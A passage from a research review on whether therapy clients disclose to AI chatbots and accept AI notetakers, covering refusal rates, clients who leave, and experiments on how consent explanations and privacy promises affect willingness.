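The conclusion that people would tell a chatbot less is supported only by the comparison with the doctor in person. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor on screen was not statistically significant. When participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had been chatting with a machine, the chatbot group averaged 5.92 and the group with the on-screen doctor averaged 5.12. Many in the second group apparently doubted that the doctor was human, so comparing these two groups was a poor test of whether people are more or less open with a machine than with a human through the same screen.

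Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes a counselling chatbot to which people disclosed less when its interface had a visual cue. A face may bring back some of the feeling of being watched. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, people felt closer to a partner whose replies contained more self-disclosure, and AI's replies contained more of it than human ones. But they felt closer to AI than to a human partner only when they believed the AI was human.

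The consequences of disclosure also differ. Admitting to hallucinations could lead to a diagnosis or a hospital stay, and a person might want to see a doctor's reaction before saying more. Someone with an embarrassing but minor secret has less to fear from telling either a person or an AI.

Kang argues that people adapt what they say to both human and AI listeners, and that some hold back more from the AI, so what they tell it isn't simply a truer version of what they would tell a human. Kang also warns that a client who knows her therapist will analyse her conversations with an AI may become as guarded with it as she is with the therapist. If Ruth tells a chatbot about her drinking because nobody will know, sending her therapist a weekly summary would remove her reason for telling it.

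### Age, gender and culture

The evidence on age is contradictory. In Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn's survey, older people were slightly more accepting of AI therapists. But *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (Gifford, 2026) reports a British YouGov poll in which 59% of adults, and 73% of those aged 55 and over, said they would never talk to an AI chatbot about their mental health. Recruitment may explain the difference. Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn used Prolific, and older people who answer paid surveys there are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. Wu and colleagues, who also used Prolific, found no significant effect of age.

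In Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn's survey, men were more positive than women about AI therapists, while women were more positive about video therapy with a human. The difference for AI therapists, calculated from the published test results, was roughly 0.36 standard deviations for chatbots and 0.44 for avatars. The gender comparison excluded the 45 non-binary participants because there were too few to analyse. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* also reports that men tend to trust AI more than women do. In the Italian survey, men were somewhat less willing than women to have AI therapy, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only about a quarter of the students were men.

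This evidence reveals very little about how culture affects clients' openness to AI. The studies come from several countries, but their questions and participants differed, so an Italian student's answers can't be compared with an American patient's. Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn suggest that people in parts of Asia might welcome AI more because therapists are scarce and stigma is strong, but only six of their participants lived in Asia, too few to test this. Sweden has a long tradition of treatment over the internet, which may have made an AI assistant seem less strange to Hlynsson and colleagues' patients.

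### Trauma and paranoia

Trauma or paranoia could plausibly make a client more or less open to AI, but none of the studies above recruited people because of either. A client with a history of abuse might feel safer with a listener that can't touch or threaten her, but she might also find a recording device unbearable if someone once used her secrets against her. A client with paranoid fears might trust a program more than a person, or might be certain that it reports to somebody.

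The closest result on paranoia comes from the Italian students, whose questionnaire included psychoticism, a trait involving unusual beliefs and experiences. Psychoticism was associated with more willingness to have AI therapy in the rejected statistical model and with less in the preferred one. Psychoticism in students is also very different from a paranoid illness. People with psychosis do take part in avatar therapy, in which patient and therapist talk with a digital figure representing the voices the patient hears, but the human therapist remains part of the treatment.

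In their trial of an AI program, Shoshani and colleagues found that symptoms of post-traumatic stress improved no more with AI than without it. These symptoms were mild on average at the start, and the trial excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. It therefore provides little evidence about clients with serious trauma, and none about whether they would find AI intrusive.

### Being willing and getting better

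The clients most willing to use AI may not be those it helps most. Békés and colleagues think AI could help people who struggle with human therapists get into care, but warn that these people could miss what they would learn from a relationship with a human therapist. *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a study in which anxiously attached people were more likely to develop unhealthy patterns of use, particularly if they had bonded emotionally with the AI and saw it as humanlike.

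Shoshani and colleagues' trial is more encouraging. They randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students, none of them in psychotherapy at the time, to 12 weeks with an AI program called Kai, to group therapy with a human therapist or to a waiting list. Anxiety fell with Kai, by only 0.9 points on average on a standard questionnaire, and rose in the other two groups. The difference was about two points, and more than half of it came from the other groups getting worse.

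Lonely and insecurely attached students used Kai more and improved more. The loneliest used it about twice as much as the least lonely, even though *Mentalizing Without a Mind* reports that lonelier people tend to trust AI less. In the researchers' analysis, greater use accounted for the whole link between loneliness and insecure attachment and the fall in anxiety. But students chose how much to use Kai, and those who felt better may have kept using it for that reason.

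The trial's human alternative was also a group. A student who fears rejection may find a group of strangers much harder to face than one therapist, so the results don't show that insecurely attached clients would do better with AI than in individual therapy.

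## Do clients who find AI intrusive refuse it, hold back or leave?

Very few people refuse an AI notetaker when a clinician asks to use one. Recorded refusals were below 0.5% in a large American health system and below 1% in a London mental health clinic for young people. Many more people say in surveys that they would rather not have a notetaker, so some probably accept one despite disliking it. We don't know whether they then say less, because nobody seems to have compared what clients disclose in therapy with and without a notetaker. Some clients have left therapists over AI, but the evidence is limited to individual cases.

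### Refusals at Kaiser Permanente

The largest count comes from Kaiser Permanente, an American organisation that both insures and treats its members. *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians*, by Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, reports that 7,260 of the organisation's doctors in Northern California used an AI notetaker in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024. Aaron Tierney and colleagues evaluated this period in 2025, and Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, cite the evaluation as finding that fewer than 0.5% of patients refused. If that rate applies to all the visits, there could have been almost 13,000 refusals.

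Neither account gives a separate figure for mental health, although doctors in mental health were among the most likely to use the tool. Patients in mental health could have refused much more often than the low overall rate suggests. For example, if mental health made up 5% of the visits and 8% of those patients refused, they would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, which could stay below 0.5% if almost everyone else agreed. All the users were physicians, so those in mental health were presumably psychiatrists, and many of their visits may not have been therapy.

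Kaiser's patients seem to have had a chance to say no. The American Medical Association reports in *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* that Kaiser produced posters and a one-page handout, and doctors obtained consent before using the software. The Permanente Federation's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes the tool as voluntary for clinicians too.

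The refusal rate depends partly on which patients doctors ask, because a doctor who expects a patient to object can write the note by hand instead, and a patient who is never asked can't be counted as refusing. Lawrence and colleagues observed and interviewed 18 clinicians at a New York medical centre, some of whom relied on a "gut feeling" to identify "the patients who won't like it". *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* also found that physicians sometimes avoided introducing the software. Counting visits instead of people may lower the rate further, because a patient who agrees at five visits can be counted five times, while one who refuses once may not be asked again.

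Kaiser also surveyed patients after visits that used the notetaker. Of the 118 who replied, two-thirds were comfortable with it, 26% were neutral and 8% felt some discomfort. With so few replies, the true share who were uncomfortable could be from about 4% to 14%, but even 4% is eight times the refusal rate. If the respondents were typical, no more than about one uncomfortable patient in 17 refused, so people in general medicine who dislike a notetaker usually put up with it.

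### Refusals in mental health care

The only count of refusals in a mental health service comes from a London outpatient clinic for children and adolescents. *Evaluating artificial intelligence ambient voice technology as a documentation assistant in psychiatry* (Stanton, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-week trial in which ten clinicians used an AI notetaker in 354 consultations. A patient or carer opted out in three recorded cases, or about 0.8%.

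Most of these consultations were probably reviews of medication for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder or general medical reviews, the two uses for which the study reports results, and none were therapy sessions. A teenager discussing the dose of her tablets may say little that she would mind a company's software processing. One clinician accounted for 135 of the 354 consultations, so the rate depends heavily on how that person asked. As at Kaiser, clinicians could write their notes by hand if they preferred.

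*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative medicine, reports that two junior doctors asked 21 patients for consent and all of them gave it. Palliative care, like psychotherapy, involves painful conversations, but with so few patients the true refusal rate could be as high as 13%.

The largest set of data from actual therapy comes from Talkspace, an online company whose clients talk to therapists by video, audio or text. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes the company's AI notetaker, which therapists could use only if they and the client had both consented. After its full launch in June 2024, the tool drafted an average of 72% of the notes that full-time therapists submitted each week and 62% of contractors' notes. Therapists had to review each draft and make at least one edit.

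AI drafted 72% of full-time therapists' notes, and each draft required the client's consent, so consent covered at least that share. The other 28% weren't all refusals, because therapists chose after each session whether to request a draft and could write the note themselves even if the client had agreed. The tool may also have been unavailable for some kinds of session. Clients' refusals can therefore explain at most 28% of the notes, and may explain hardly any.

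Therapists' habits probably account for much of the rest. The weekly share of contractors' notes drafted by AI ranged from 29% to 69% after the launch, and clients' willingness is unlikely to have changed that much in under a year.

The 72% doesn't measure clients' comfort either. Talkspace asked therapists to rate the notes, and nearly all the ratings were positive, but Padmanabhan gives no ratings from clients and doesn't say how many of them declined. Clients consented before the therapist first used the tool in their online therapy room, so consenting once could apparently cover months of notes, however the client felt later. Clients who stay longer also count for more, since someone who attends 50 sessions generates 50 notes and someone who objects and quits after two generates only two.

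All five authors work for Talkspace. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but the company decided what to measure and benefits if people consider the tool acceptable. The paper uses "acceptable" to mean acceptable to therapists.

One comparison suggests that recording did not put many clients off. Some Talkspace clients write to their therapists and wait for a reply. The platform already stores these messages, so an AI note requires no new recording. If many clients had refused to let software record their voices, AI-drafted notes should have been much rarer for live sessions than for messages. Full-time therapists used AI for 74% of their notes on messages and 72% on live sessions. The comparison is rough because live sessions include text chats and a client's consent may have covered both kinds of therapy. People who choose therapy through an app may also be less troubled by software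 than other clients.

Some therapy clients do refuse AI. For *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 clinicians in mid-2025. Three raised clients' discomfort or refusal, and the researchers report that some clients had not consented to AI in sessions because of privacy. The clinicians described what their clients had done, which is better evidence than a guess about how clients might feel, but they gave no numbers.

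Johnson and colleagues surveyed 278 mental health professionals. Those who listed clients' discomfort among their concerns were no less likely than the others to use AI every day in client-facing work, including transcribing sessions. They may have met little resistance from clients, or used AI mainly with clients who didn't mind.

### Recorded therapy before AI

Therapists and researchers recorded sessions long before AI could write notes, so there is some evidence on how clients react to a recorder alone. Most say they get used to it.

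*The experience of adolescents participating in a randomised clinical trial* is based on interviews with 76 young people whose therapy the researchers had taped. Fourteen described the recording as weird or awkward, and some were conscious that there would be a record of what they said. But 29 said they had got used to the recorder. A 17-year-old said he occasionally looked at it but wasn't wary of what he was saying.

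The results are similar even with more sensitive subjects. *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care* reports on people who had gone to an emergency department after self-harm or with suicidal thoughts. All those interviewed about their follow-up sessions were indifferent to the recording, and several forgot about it once the session began. In *Comparing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Virtual Human*, a pilot of stress management for distressed women, 26 participants didn't mind the audio recording, three forgot about it and four felt slightly more self-conscious. Some of these women worked with a virtual human or an electronic manual instead of a therapist.

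These results make it less likely that recording alone would make most clients hold back. But all the participants had joined studies that involved recording, and people who strongly objected to it would probably have stayed away. The participants also judged their own openness, and someone who had kept a secret from her therapist because of the recording might not admit it to the researchers who recorded her.

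The recordings also went to researchers, not to a software company. A client who dislikes the microphone may stop noticing it by the third session, but getting used to it won't help if she is worried about where the data go, and each session adds to what the company might hold.

In the self-harm study, it was the practitioners who worried about recording. They felt scrutinised, and one became very conscious of what they were saying. In Stanton and colleagues' study of an AI notetaker, clinicians worried that patients and carers would be reluctant to accept it, but the patients' feedback did not support this. Together with the earlier survey, in which patients were more willing than clinicians to have sessions recorded, these findings suggest that therapists who expect clients to object may partly be describing their own discomfort.

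### Do people say less with an AI notetaker?

Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist, told NPR that clients' awareness of something else listening "can subtly alter their disclosure". This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

In Stanton and colleagues' London clinic, 25 patients or carers completed a questionnaire about the notetaker. Almost all (96%) felt comfortable exploring their issues with the clinician, and 88% did not feel restricted in what they could say. By contrast, 35% of the medical patients whom Lawrence and colleagues surveyed expected to censor themselves on mental health. The two results may be closer than they look, because with only 25 answers, the true share who felt restricted in the London clinic could be as high as 30%. People who held back may also have been less likely to fill in the questionnaire.

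Some people agree to AI at first and object later. *Impact of Ambient Scribes* describes how patients may agree at the start of a visit but ask the doctor to switch the software off partway through, or hesitate when the conversation turns to mental or sexual health. If Ruth asked her therapist to stop the recording before she talked about her drinking, the therapist would learn that the notetaker bothered her and would still hear about the drinking. A clinic that noted only her initial answer would count her as having accepted the notetaker.

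Clients with paranoia or a history of trauma might be the most likely to hold back. Tabner (2025), in *The challenges of ambient scribe technology in mental health*, warns that knowing an unseen tool is analysing their conversation could be triggering for these patients. Tabner manages the mental health business of Accurx, which sells an AI notetaker, and the article introduces a company report based partly on conversations with patients and National Health Service (NHS) mental health staff. Accurx's *Beyond the hype* describes a possible "chilling effect" on what these patients disclose.

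Accurx has little obvious reason to exaggerate the risks of its own kind of product, although it also promotes a pause button as part of the solution. The bigger weakness is that it warns of the effect without measuring it. It gives no evidence of how many people with paranoia would object, or whether pausing the software would reassure someone who suspects that it is still listening.

Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists (RCPsych, 2026) announced in May that it was developing guidance with NHS England for patients with mental health needs or learning disabilities and for neurodivergent people, who it said may be sensitive about privacy and trust. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* describes a public consultation in which participants wanted clinicians to be free not to use AI scribes in some sensitive conversations, such as those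 about domestic abuse.

The studies so far were not designed to detect whether clients withhold information. GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) evaluated a notetaker at several NHS organisations, including a mental health trust. Its four hypotheses concerned the time clinicians spend directly with patients, appointment length, and clinicians' and patients' experiences. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* used simulated patients, who can describe how a consultation felt but have no secrets of their own at stake.

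Comparing clinical notes written with and without AI is a poor way to find out whether patients say less when it is used, because the software may also change what gets recorded. It might write down a remark about poor sleep that a busy doctor would have left out, so the note could get longer even if the patient had said less. *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care* points out that little is known about how AI notetakers affect the recording of psychiatric symptoms.

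### Clients who leave

Molly Quinn, the Arkansas librarian who left her therapist after discovering an iPad in the session, asked to research AI notetakers rather than refusing outright when her therapist mentioned trying one, NPR reports. She wanted to know whether her words would stay on the device or go to the cloud. The session moved on, and when she realised that the iPad was recording her, she froze for a while, then carried on talking.

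Quinn began to feel sick about it only after she had left the office. She felt the therapist had disregarded something she'd said she wasn't comfortable with. She cancelled her next appointment, and although the therapist offered to stop using the tool, Quinn felt that "the trust was gone". That was in November. By January she had found another therapist and had told them from the start that she didn't want AI in her sessions.

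Quinn would have seemed to accept the AI during the session. She stayed to the end and kept talking, and the software could have produced a normal note. Her objection would not have shown up in a study that measured only completed sessions, and in a single practice's dropout figures she would have looked the same as someone who had given up on therapy altogether.

Quinn's case is weaker evidence about how clients react to a notetaker they have agreed to, because she had asked for time and her therapist went ahead without an answer. A hidden tape recorder might have ended the relationship too. Dina also left after finding out that her therapist was secretly using AI for help with responses. Clients who hear about AI in advance can refuse it and keep their therapist. If they find out later, they can't take back what the software has already processed.

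Two cases can't show how often clients leave, and neither can stated intentions like those in Shaw and Bell's vignette study. One patient in Lawrence and colleagues' survey wrote, "I would never see a doctor who uses this", but writing that is much easier than finding a new doctor.

Talkspace's caseload figures don't show whether clients stayed after the notetaker arrived. Full-time therapists then saw an average of 19.4 clients a week, up from 18.0 in the same months a year earlier, but new clients could have replaced any who left. Padmanabhan also acknowledges that natural growth or other changes to the platform may explain the increase.

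### Why people who dislike AI still agree to it

The table compares what people say about notetakers with what they do. It includes two of the surveys of medical patients described earlier.

| What was measured | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would be unlikely to opt in | 54 fracture patients in England | 24% |
| Expected a negative effect on visits | 1,893 primary care patients in California | 19% |
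| Felt some discomfort after a visit with the tool | 118 Kaiser patients | 8% |
| Opted out | Patients or carers at a London mental health clinic | 0.8% |
| Refused | Kaiser patients | Below 0.5% |

Different people answered in each row, so the table doesn't show anyone changing their mind. But the drop from about a fifth or a quarter to less than 1% is too large to dismiss.

Experience with AI may remove some worries. Nearly half of the patients in Kaiser's survey thought their doctor had spent less time looking at the computer, and more than a third said the doctor had spent more time than usual speaking directly to them. This could help explain why patients were less uncomfortable after a visit than surveys of expectations would suggest, but not why so few people refuse the first time, before they have seen any benefit.

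Deference to the clinician probably explains part of it. A New York physician asked Lawrence and colleagues, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" In *Beyond the hype*, Tabner warns that high opt-in rates in mental health care may also reflect compliance instead of comfort. A therapy client might find it even harder to refuse, because she has to keep discussing her private life with the person she has just turned down. But people who agree to please a clinician don't always feel pressured. Another physician's patients said, "Anything to help you, Doc", and some of them may have wanted to save a doctor they liked some typing.

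Other people may agree because they don't understand what the software does. In *When the Chart Is Watching Back*, written for the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, family therapist Ezra Lockhart describes clinics where signs mention an "AI scribe" but rarely explain how the data flow or whether patients can opt out. Even a formal consent process can leave people confused. In the trial with taped therapy, 15 of the young people seemed to think the research and the therapy were the same thing, or were unclear about the difference.

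Clients may also fear losing their care. One patient in Lawrence and colleagues' study wanted to know whether they could opt out or whether this was how the office would work from now on. Someone who has waited six months for a therapist may not want to risk asking, even if the therapist would gladly take notes by hand.

Finally, many people may not care. A patient in the self-harm study had "no particular feelings about it really", and about a quarter of the Kaiser patients were neutral. A low refusal rate is not worrying if clients accept AI because they are indifferent, but if they accept it out of deference or fear, some could be guarding what they say.

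### How to tell the explanations apart

A therapy service could log how many clients it asked about a notetaker, how many refused, and how many later asked to pause it or withdrew their consent. It would also need to log the clients whom therapists decided not to ask. These records would give a refusal rate for therapy separate from medication appointments, but they wouldn't show why people agreed.

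A service could test for deference by randomly assigning clients to answer either to the therapist in person or on a private form before the session, with yes and no equally easy to choose on the form. If more clients refused on the form, the therapist's presence probably keeps some from saying no. To test for fear of losing care, the service could give every client the same form, adding to half the forms a statement that refusing won't affect their place, fee or choice of therapist. More refusals among clients who read the statement would suggest that some of the others were afraid to refuse.

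Researchers could check understanding more easily, by asking clients a week after they consent to explain in their own words what the software records and who receives it. If those who understood were also more likely to withdraw, some of the original agreement had depended on not knowing. Comfort ratings that the therapist never sees would help to identify indifference, because a client who really doesn't mind should give the same answer in private as she gave her therapist.

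Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether clients hold back. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two notetakers or to their usual way of writing notes. That trial was about paperwork and burnout, but researchers could run a similar one with therapists. Randomising therapists and following all their clients would keep those who refuse the software in the study, whereas randomising only clients who had already consented would exclude many of the people most likely to object.

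After each session, clients could answer a confidential question about whether they had left out something they had meant to say. Researchers could also compare the two groups' ratings of the alliance, their symptoms and how long they stayed in therapy. Switching the notetaker on and off between sessions with the same client would be cheaper, but Ruth might then wait for a week without the notetaker to talk about her drinking. Researchers could wrongly conclude that the software had stopped her from raising the subject, when she had only put it off.

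Talkspace may already have the data to study whether its notetaker makes clients leave. It gave the notetaker to one group of therapists in April 2024, about two months before the rest. Researchers could check whether that group's clients quit more often in those two months than other therapists' clients. Talkspace chose the early group because it expected good feedback from them, and these therapists may also have been unusually good at keeping clients. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing each group's dropout rate with its own rate before April.

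## Which explanations make clients more or less willing?

An explanation can make people more or less willing to accept AI, depending on its content. In the most relevant study, far fewer medical patients agreed to an AI notetaker after reading about data storage and corporate involvement than after reading a brief description. In other experiments, people became more willing to use AI when they read that it would protect their data or that a professional would oversee it. But nobody seems to have compared explanations among therapy clients deciding whether to accept a tool their own therapist wants to use.

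### One notetaker, two descriptions

In the study of notetakers, Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients through Dscout, an app that recruits people for research. The patients came from the same health system as the 18 New York clinicians mentioned earlier, whom the team also observed and interviewed. All 103 said a notetaker had been used in at least one of their appointments. The survey took an hour, paid $30, and asked about both real and imagined appointments.

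The patients considered two consent texts. The brief one gave basic information about the technology, and 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to the notetaker. The expanded one added details about the AI's features, data storage and company involvement, and only 57 patients (55.3%) agreed.

Agreement therefore fell by 27 people, or 26 percentage points. This is a net figure, so at least 27 of the 84 who accepted the brief text, about a third, must have refused the expanded one. The number could be as high as 46 if all 19 who refused the brief text accepted the expanded one, though details about storage and companies seem unlikely to have persuaded many people. Even if 46 people switched to refusing and 19 to accepting, the drop would be too large to be explained by chance.

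The cause of the drop is much less clear, because the expanded text added several details at once. Patients might have balked at the company, how long it would keep the data, or software that did more than take notes. Asking people a second time may also have contributed, by suggesting that there was something to worry about. One physician in the study had noticed this in ordinary appointments, where some patients wanted to know why they were being asked at all. Lawrence and colleagues say their study can't identify causes.

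The patients were also responding to a scenario, and people may behave differently in an appointment. Nineteen of the 103 patients (18%) refused even the brief version, whereas fewer than 0.5% of Kaiser Permanente's patients refused in practice. All 103 said they had experience of a notetaker, so some of the 19 had presumably accepted one in person. The drop of 27 is therefore stronger evidence that the added details matter to people than it is of how many would refuse face to face.

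The participants also differed from typical therapy clients. They were answering as patients in general medicine, and 84 of them had finished college. People with less education might find an expanded text harder to follow, which could make them either more suspicious or more inclined to trust the doctor and sign.

### The facts patients asked for

The expanded text covered subjects that almost everyone in the survey cared about. When Lawrence and colleagues asked patients what would matter in deciding whether to consent, 99 (96.1%) said how the audio was used, 99 said where it was sent and 101 (98.1%) said who could access it. Eighty (77.7%) wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded appointment carried legal risks.

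Sixty-one patients (59.2%) also did not want their data shared with the vendor, the company that makes the software, though notetakers commonly do this. The other 42 did not object, so at least 42 of the 84 patients who accepted the brief text did. One physician in the study had learned from the product team that the data would be stored for up to a year and that the team would study transcripts to improve the technology. If the notetaker worked that way, at least half of the patients who accepted the brief text were agreeing to something they didn't want.

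By the same arithmetic, at least 15 of the 57 who accepted the expanded text also objected to sharing data with the vendor. Some may have thought the benefits outweighed that objection, and some may have read the text quickly, as people often do with consent forms.

Patients' comfort also depended on what the software would do with the conversation. Sixty-five patients (63.1%) were comfortable with it writing routine notes, 44 (42.7%) with it contributing to treatment plans and 31 (30.1%) with it contributing to a diagnosis. A patient who assumed from the brief text that the software only typed up notes might have thought it would do some of a doctor's work when she read about its AI features.

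Patients who agree may still guard what they say. In the same survey, 36 patients (35.0%) expected to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 42 (40.8%) sexual health and 53 (51.5%) illicit activity. Lawrence and colleagues don't report whether the expanded text changed these expectations. The text could have made people more guarded by reminding them of the company, or less guarded by replacing vague fears with facts. One patient would feel "violated" if a doctor recorded private problems, unless the recording could be deleted, so some people's openness may depend on a specific promise, such as deletion.

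### Explaining the purpose

Clinicians often begin by explaining what the notetaker is for. In *Patient consent example*, a script from Nabla, which sells a notetaker, the clinician says that the tool makes notes easier to write and leaves more time for the patient's care. This seems a sensible way to start, but it's unclear how much it increases clients' willingness.

The best evidence about purpose comes from heart medicine. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 US patients to imagine that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch that uses AI to look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The patients read labels that described the device and varied independently on eight points, including its accuracy, its benefits over usual care and whether a professional checked the results. This let the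 researchers estimate the effect of each point, which Lawrence and colleagues could not do.

In one part of the experiment, patients chose between two labels at a time, and a statement of how the AI improved on usual care raised the chance that they would choose to use a device by 15.6 percentage points. The statement made no detectable difference in the other part, where patients saw one label at a time and rated how likely they would be to use the device.

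The second result is closer to what happens in therapy, because Ruth would hear one description of one notetaker rather than compare two labels and see that only one claims a benefit. However, the second analysis adjusted for how believable people found the label. The statement about benefits made labels more believable, so the adjustment may have hidden part of that statement's effect.

The benefit a therapist describes also has to be real. If Ruth's therapist already gives her full attention and writes the note afterwards, the honest explanation is that the software saves the therapist time. That might be enough for some clients. One patient in Lawrence and colleagues' study asked, "if it makes their job easier, why not?" Other clients might wonder why they should give up some privacy to save their therapist time.

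### Promises about privacy

*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of explanations in mental health. The researchers asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and emotions. Every student read the same basic description. The researchers randomly assigned students to also read a privacy assurance, a warning about the chatbot's limits, both or neither.

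The assurance was that the chatbot would collect as little personal information as possible, protect it, not use identifiable information for unrelated purposes, and tell users how it handled their information. The warning was that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, psychotherapy or crisis care, and that people in severe distress should contact a professional. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

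| What students read | Willing to use it as a supplement | Likely to over-rely on it | Willing to seek professional help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.34 |
| With privacy assurance | 3.66 | 3.03 | 3.39 |
| With warning about limits | 3.48 | 2.66 | 3.77 |
| With both | 4.00 | 2.42 | 3.96 |

The privacy assurance alone raised willingness by 0.38 points. The warning about the chatbot's limits raised it by 0.20, perhaps because students saw it as a sign of honesty. But students were asked about using the chatbot as a supplement in appropriate situations, and they had just read in the warning what appropriate use was. Some of the increase may come from students giving the answer they thought responsible.

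These results are consistent with the drop in Lawrence and colleagues' survey. Both studies gave people more information about data, but Zhang and colleagues added promises that anyone would welcome, while Lawrence and colleagues added facts about storage and companies that many patients disliked. Researchers can attach any promise to an imaginary chatbot, but a therapist can offer the same reassurance only if her software works that way.

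Zhu and colleagues found that information about data mattered less than several other kinds of information. When patients compared labels, letting them opt in to data sharing rather than opt out raised the chance of choosing a device by 10.9 percentage points, but it had no detectable effect on their intention to use a device when they saw one label at a time. The researchers suggest that patients may find data privacy too abstract, or may have assumed that basic protections were in place because their doctor had recommended the device.

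The experiment doesn't show that therapy clients care little about privacy. Every label offered patients some control over data sharing, so the study compared two kinds of control, not control with no control. By contrast, only some labels included professional oversight, which makes a large effect easier to find. Heartbeat records also reveal much less than records of what a client told her therapist about her marriage.

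### Deletion, model training and closed systems

Therapists who want to reassure clients can often be more specific than "your data are safe". They may be able to say that the company deletes the recording, that it doesn't train its models on sessions, or that the data stay in a closed system, which doesn't share them with anyone else.

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested similar features with 354 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly for emotional or social support. The features were nine privacy and security controls from existing chatbots. Each participant imagined considering a new chatbot for anxiety, low mood or relationship problems and rated four of the controls, one at a time.

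Being able to delete conversations or an entire account raised willingness the most, more than being able to opt out of model training or having the AI run only on the person's own device. Local processing can offer stronger protection, since the conversations need never reach the company, but participants had trouble understanding how it and the training opt-out worked. Deletion needs little explanation because almost everyone has deleted a file or a message.

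Participants recognised that an extra identity check at login would protect them, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot because it would get in the way when they were upset. The results were similar whether people imagined discussing anxiety, low mood or relationships.

Kwesi and colleagues' study has an important weakness as a test of explanations. It asked participants how each control would change their willingness compared with not having it, so it measured what people believe would influence them. Zhang and colleagues' design is stronger in this respect because each student read and rated only one version. Kwesi and colleagues also told participants to assume that each control was available exactly as described, but many still doubted that it would work as promised.

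Other chatbot users share that doubt. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a few interviewees wanted conversations deleted automatically, and one wanted independent checks that companies delete what they say they will. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Ten withheld or disguised details to protect themselves, including a woman who asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a fictional character. Five others believed that trying to protect their information was pointless. A believable promise about data might persuade the ten to say more, but the five already use the chatbot freely and may see any promise as a formality.

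Some people say they have acted on companies' promises. Several participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had chosen the chatbot Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections its maker, Anthropic, stated at the time. One used Claude almost exclusively for anything to do with mental health, partly because of ChatGPT's reputation. Unlike most of the evidence on explanations, these reports concern real decisions, but people who read privacy policies before choosing a chatbot are probably unusual.

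A promise about how session data is handled can also become false when the software company changes its policy. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that SimplePractice, whose software therapists use for scheduling and billing, announced that it would begin keeping AI-created transcripts of sessions by default. The company said it would remove identifying details, but therapists objected over privacy and consent. A therapist who had told her clients that the software kept no transcripts would have had to correct what she told them.

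None of these studies tested how clients respond when their own therapist gives them an assurance about deletion, model training or closed systems. Nabla's example script for clinicians includes one, that the audio "will not be saved", but the company gives no evidence of how patients respond. Such an assurance might work better in therapy than it does for a chatbot, because the client already knows and trusts the therapist, or worse, if the client doubts that a therapist can know what a software company does. Some clinicians in Lawrence and colleagues' study were unsure how the data were stored.

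### Saying who is responsible

In research on what reassures people, the most consistent finding is that they want a professional in charge. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, stating on a device's label that a health professional oversaw the AI's results raised the chance of choosing the device by 17.9 percentage points, more than any other item on the label. This statement also raised people's intention to use the device when they saw one label at a time, and it was the only item that clearly made them more likely to say the label helped them decide.

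The effect was larger for people who knew less about AI (25 points, compared with 10 for those very familiar with it) and for people aged 55 or over (30 points, compared with 13 or 14 in the younger groups). Clients who can't judge the software may rely on their judgment of the person who checks it.

People with experience of mental health care say much the same. In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, participants were open to AI that tracked symptoms or helped clinicians weigh up treatments, provided that humans supervised the final decisions. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 US adults, 43% of whom had at some point been told they had a mental illness. If a professional and a computer program made an error while treating someone together, 82% said the professional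 would be responsible.

So a therapist who says she will check the AI's work is promising what people already expect of her. In the University of Calgary's sample script, the clinician warns that the draft may contain errors and adds, "I remain responsible for checking it carefully."

But this promise addresses only some worries. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, 66 of the 103 patients held physicians responsible for medical errors linked to the notetaker, but only six held them responsible for a data breach, for which 79 blamed the vendor. Knowing that her therapist reads every draft helps Ruth if she is afraid that the note will misquote her, but not if she is afraid of what the company might do with the recording.

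Oversight could also be less reassuring in therapy than it is for a smartwatch. A patient wants a cardiologist to check the watch's results because the cardiologist knows more about hearts. A client who receives an AI-assisted reply may think the therapist should have written it, and learning that the therapist only approved it would then confirm the complaint. Although a therapist was still in charge, Shaw and Bell's participants disliked AI help with replies even when the therapist disclosed it.

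### Explaining how the AI works

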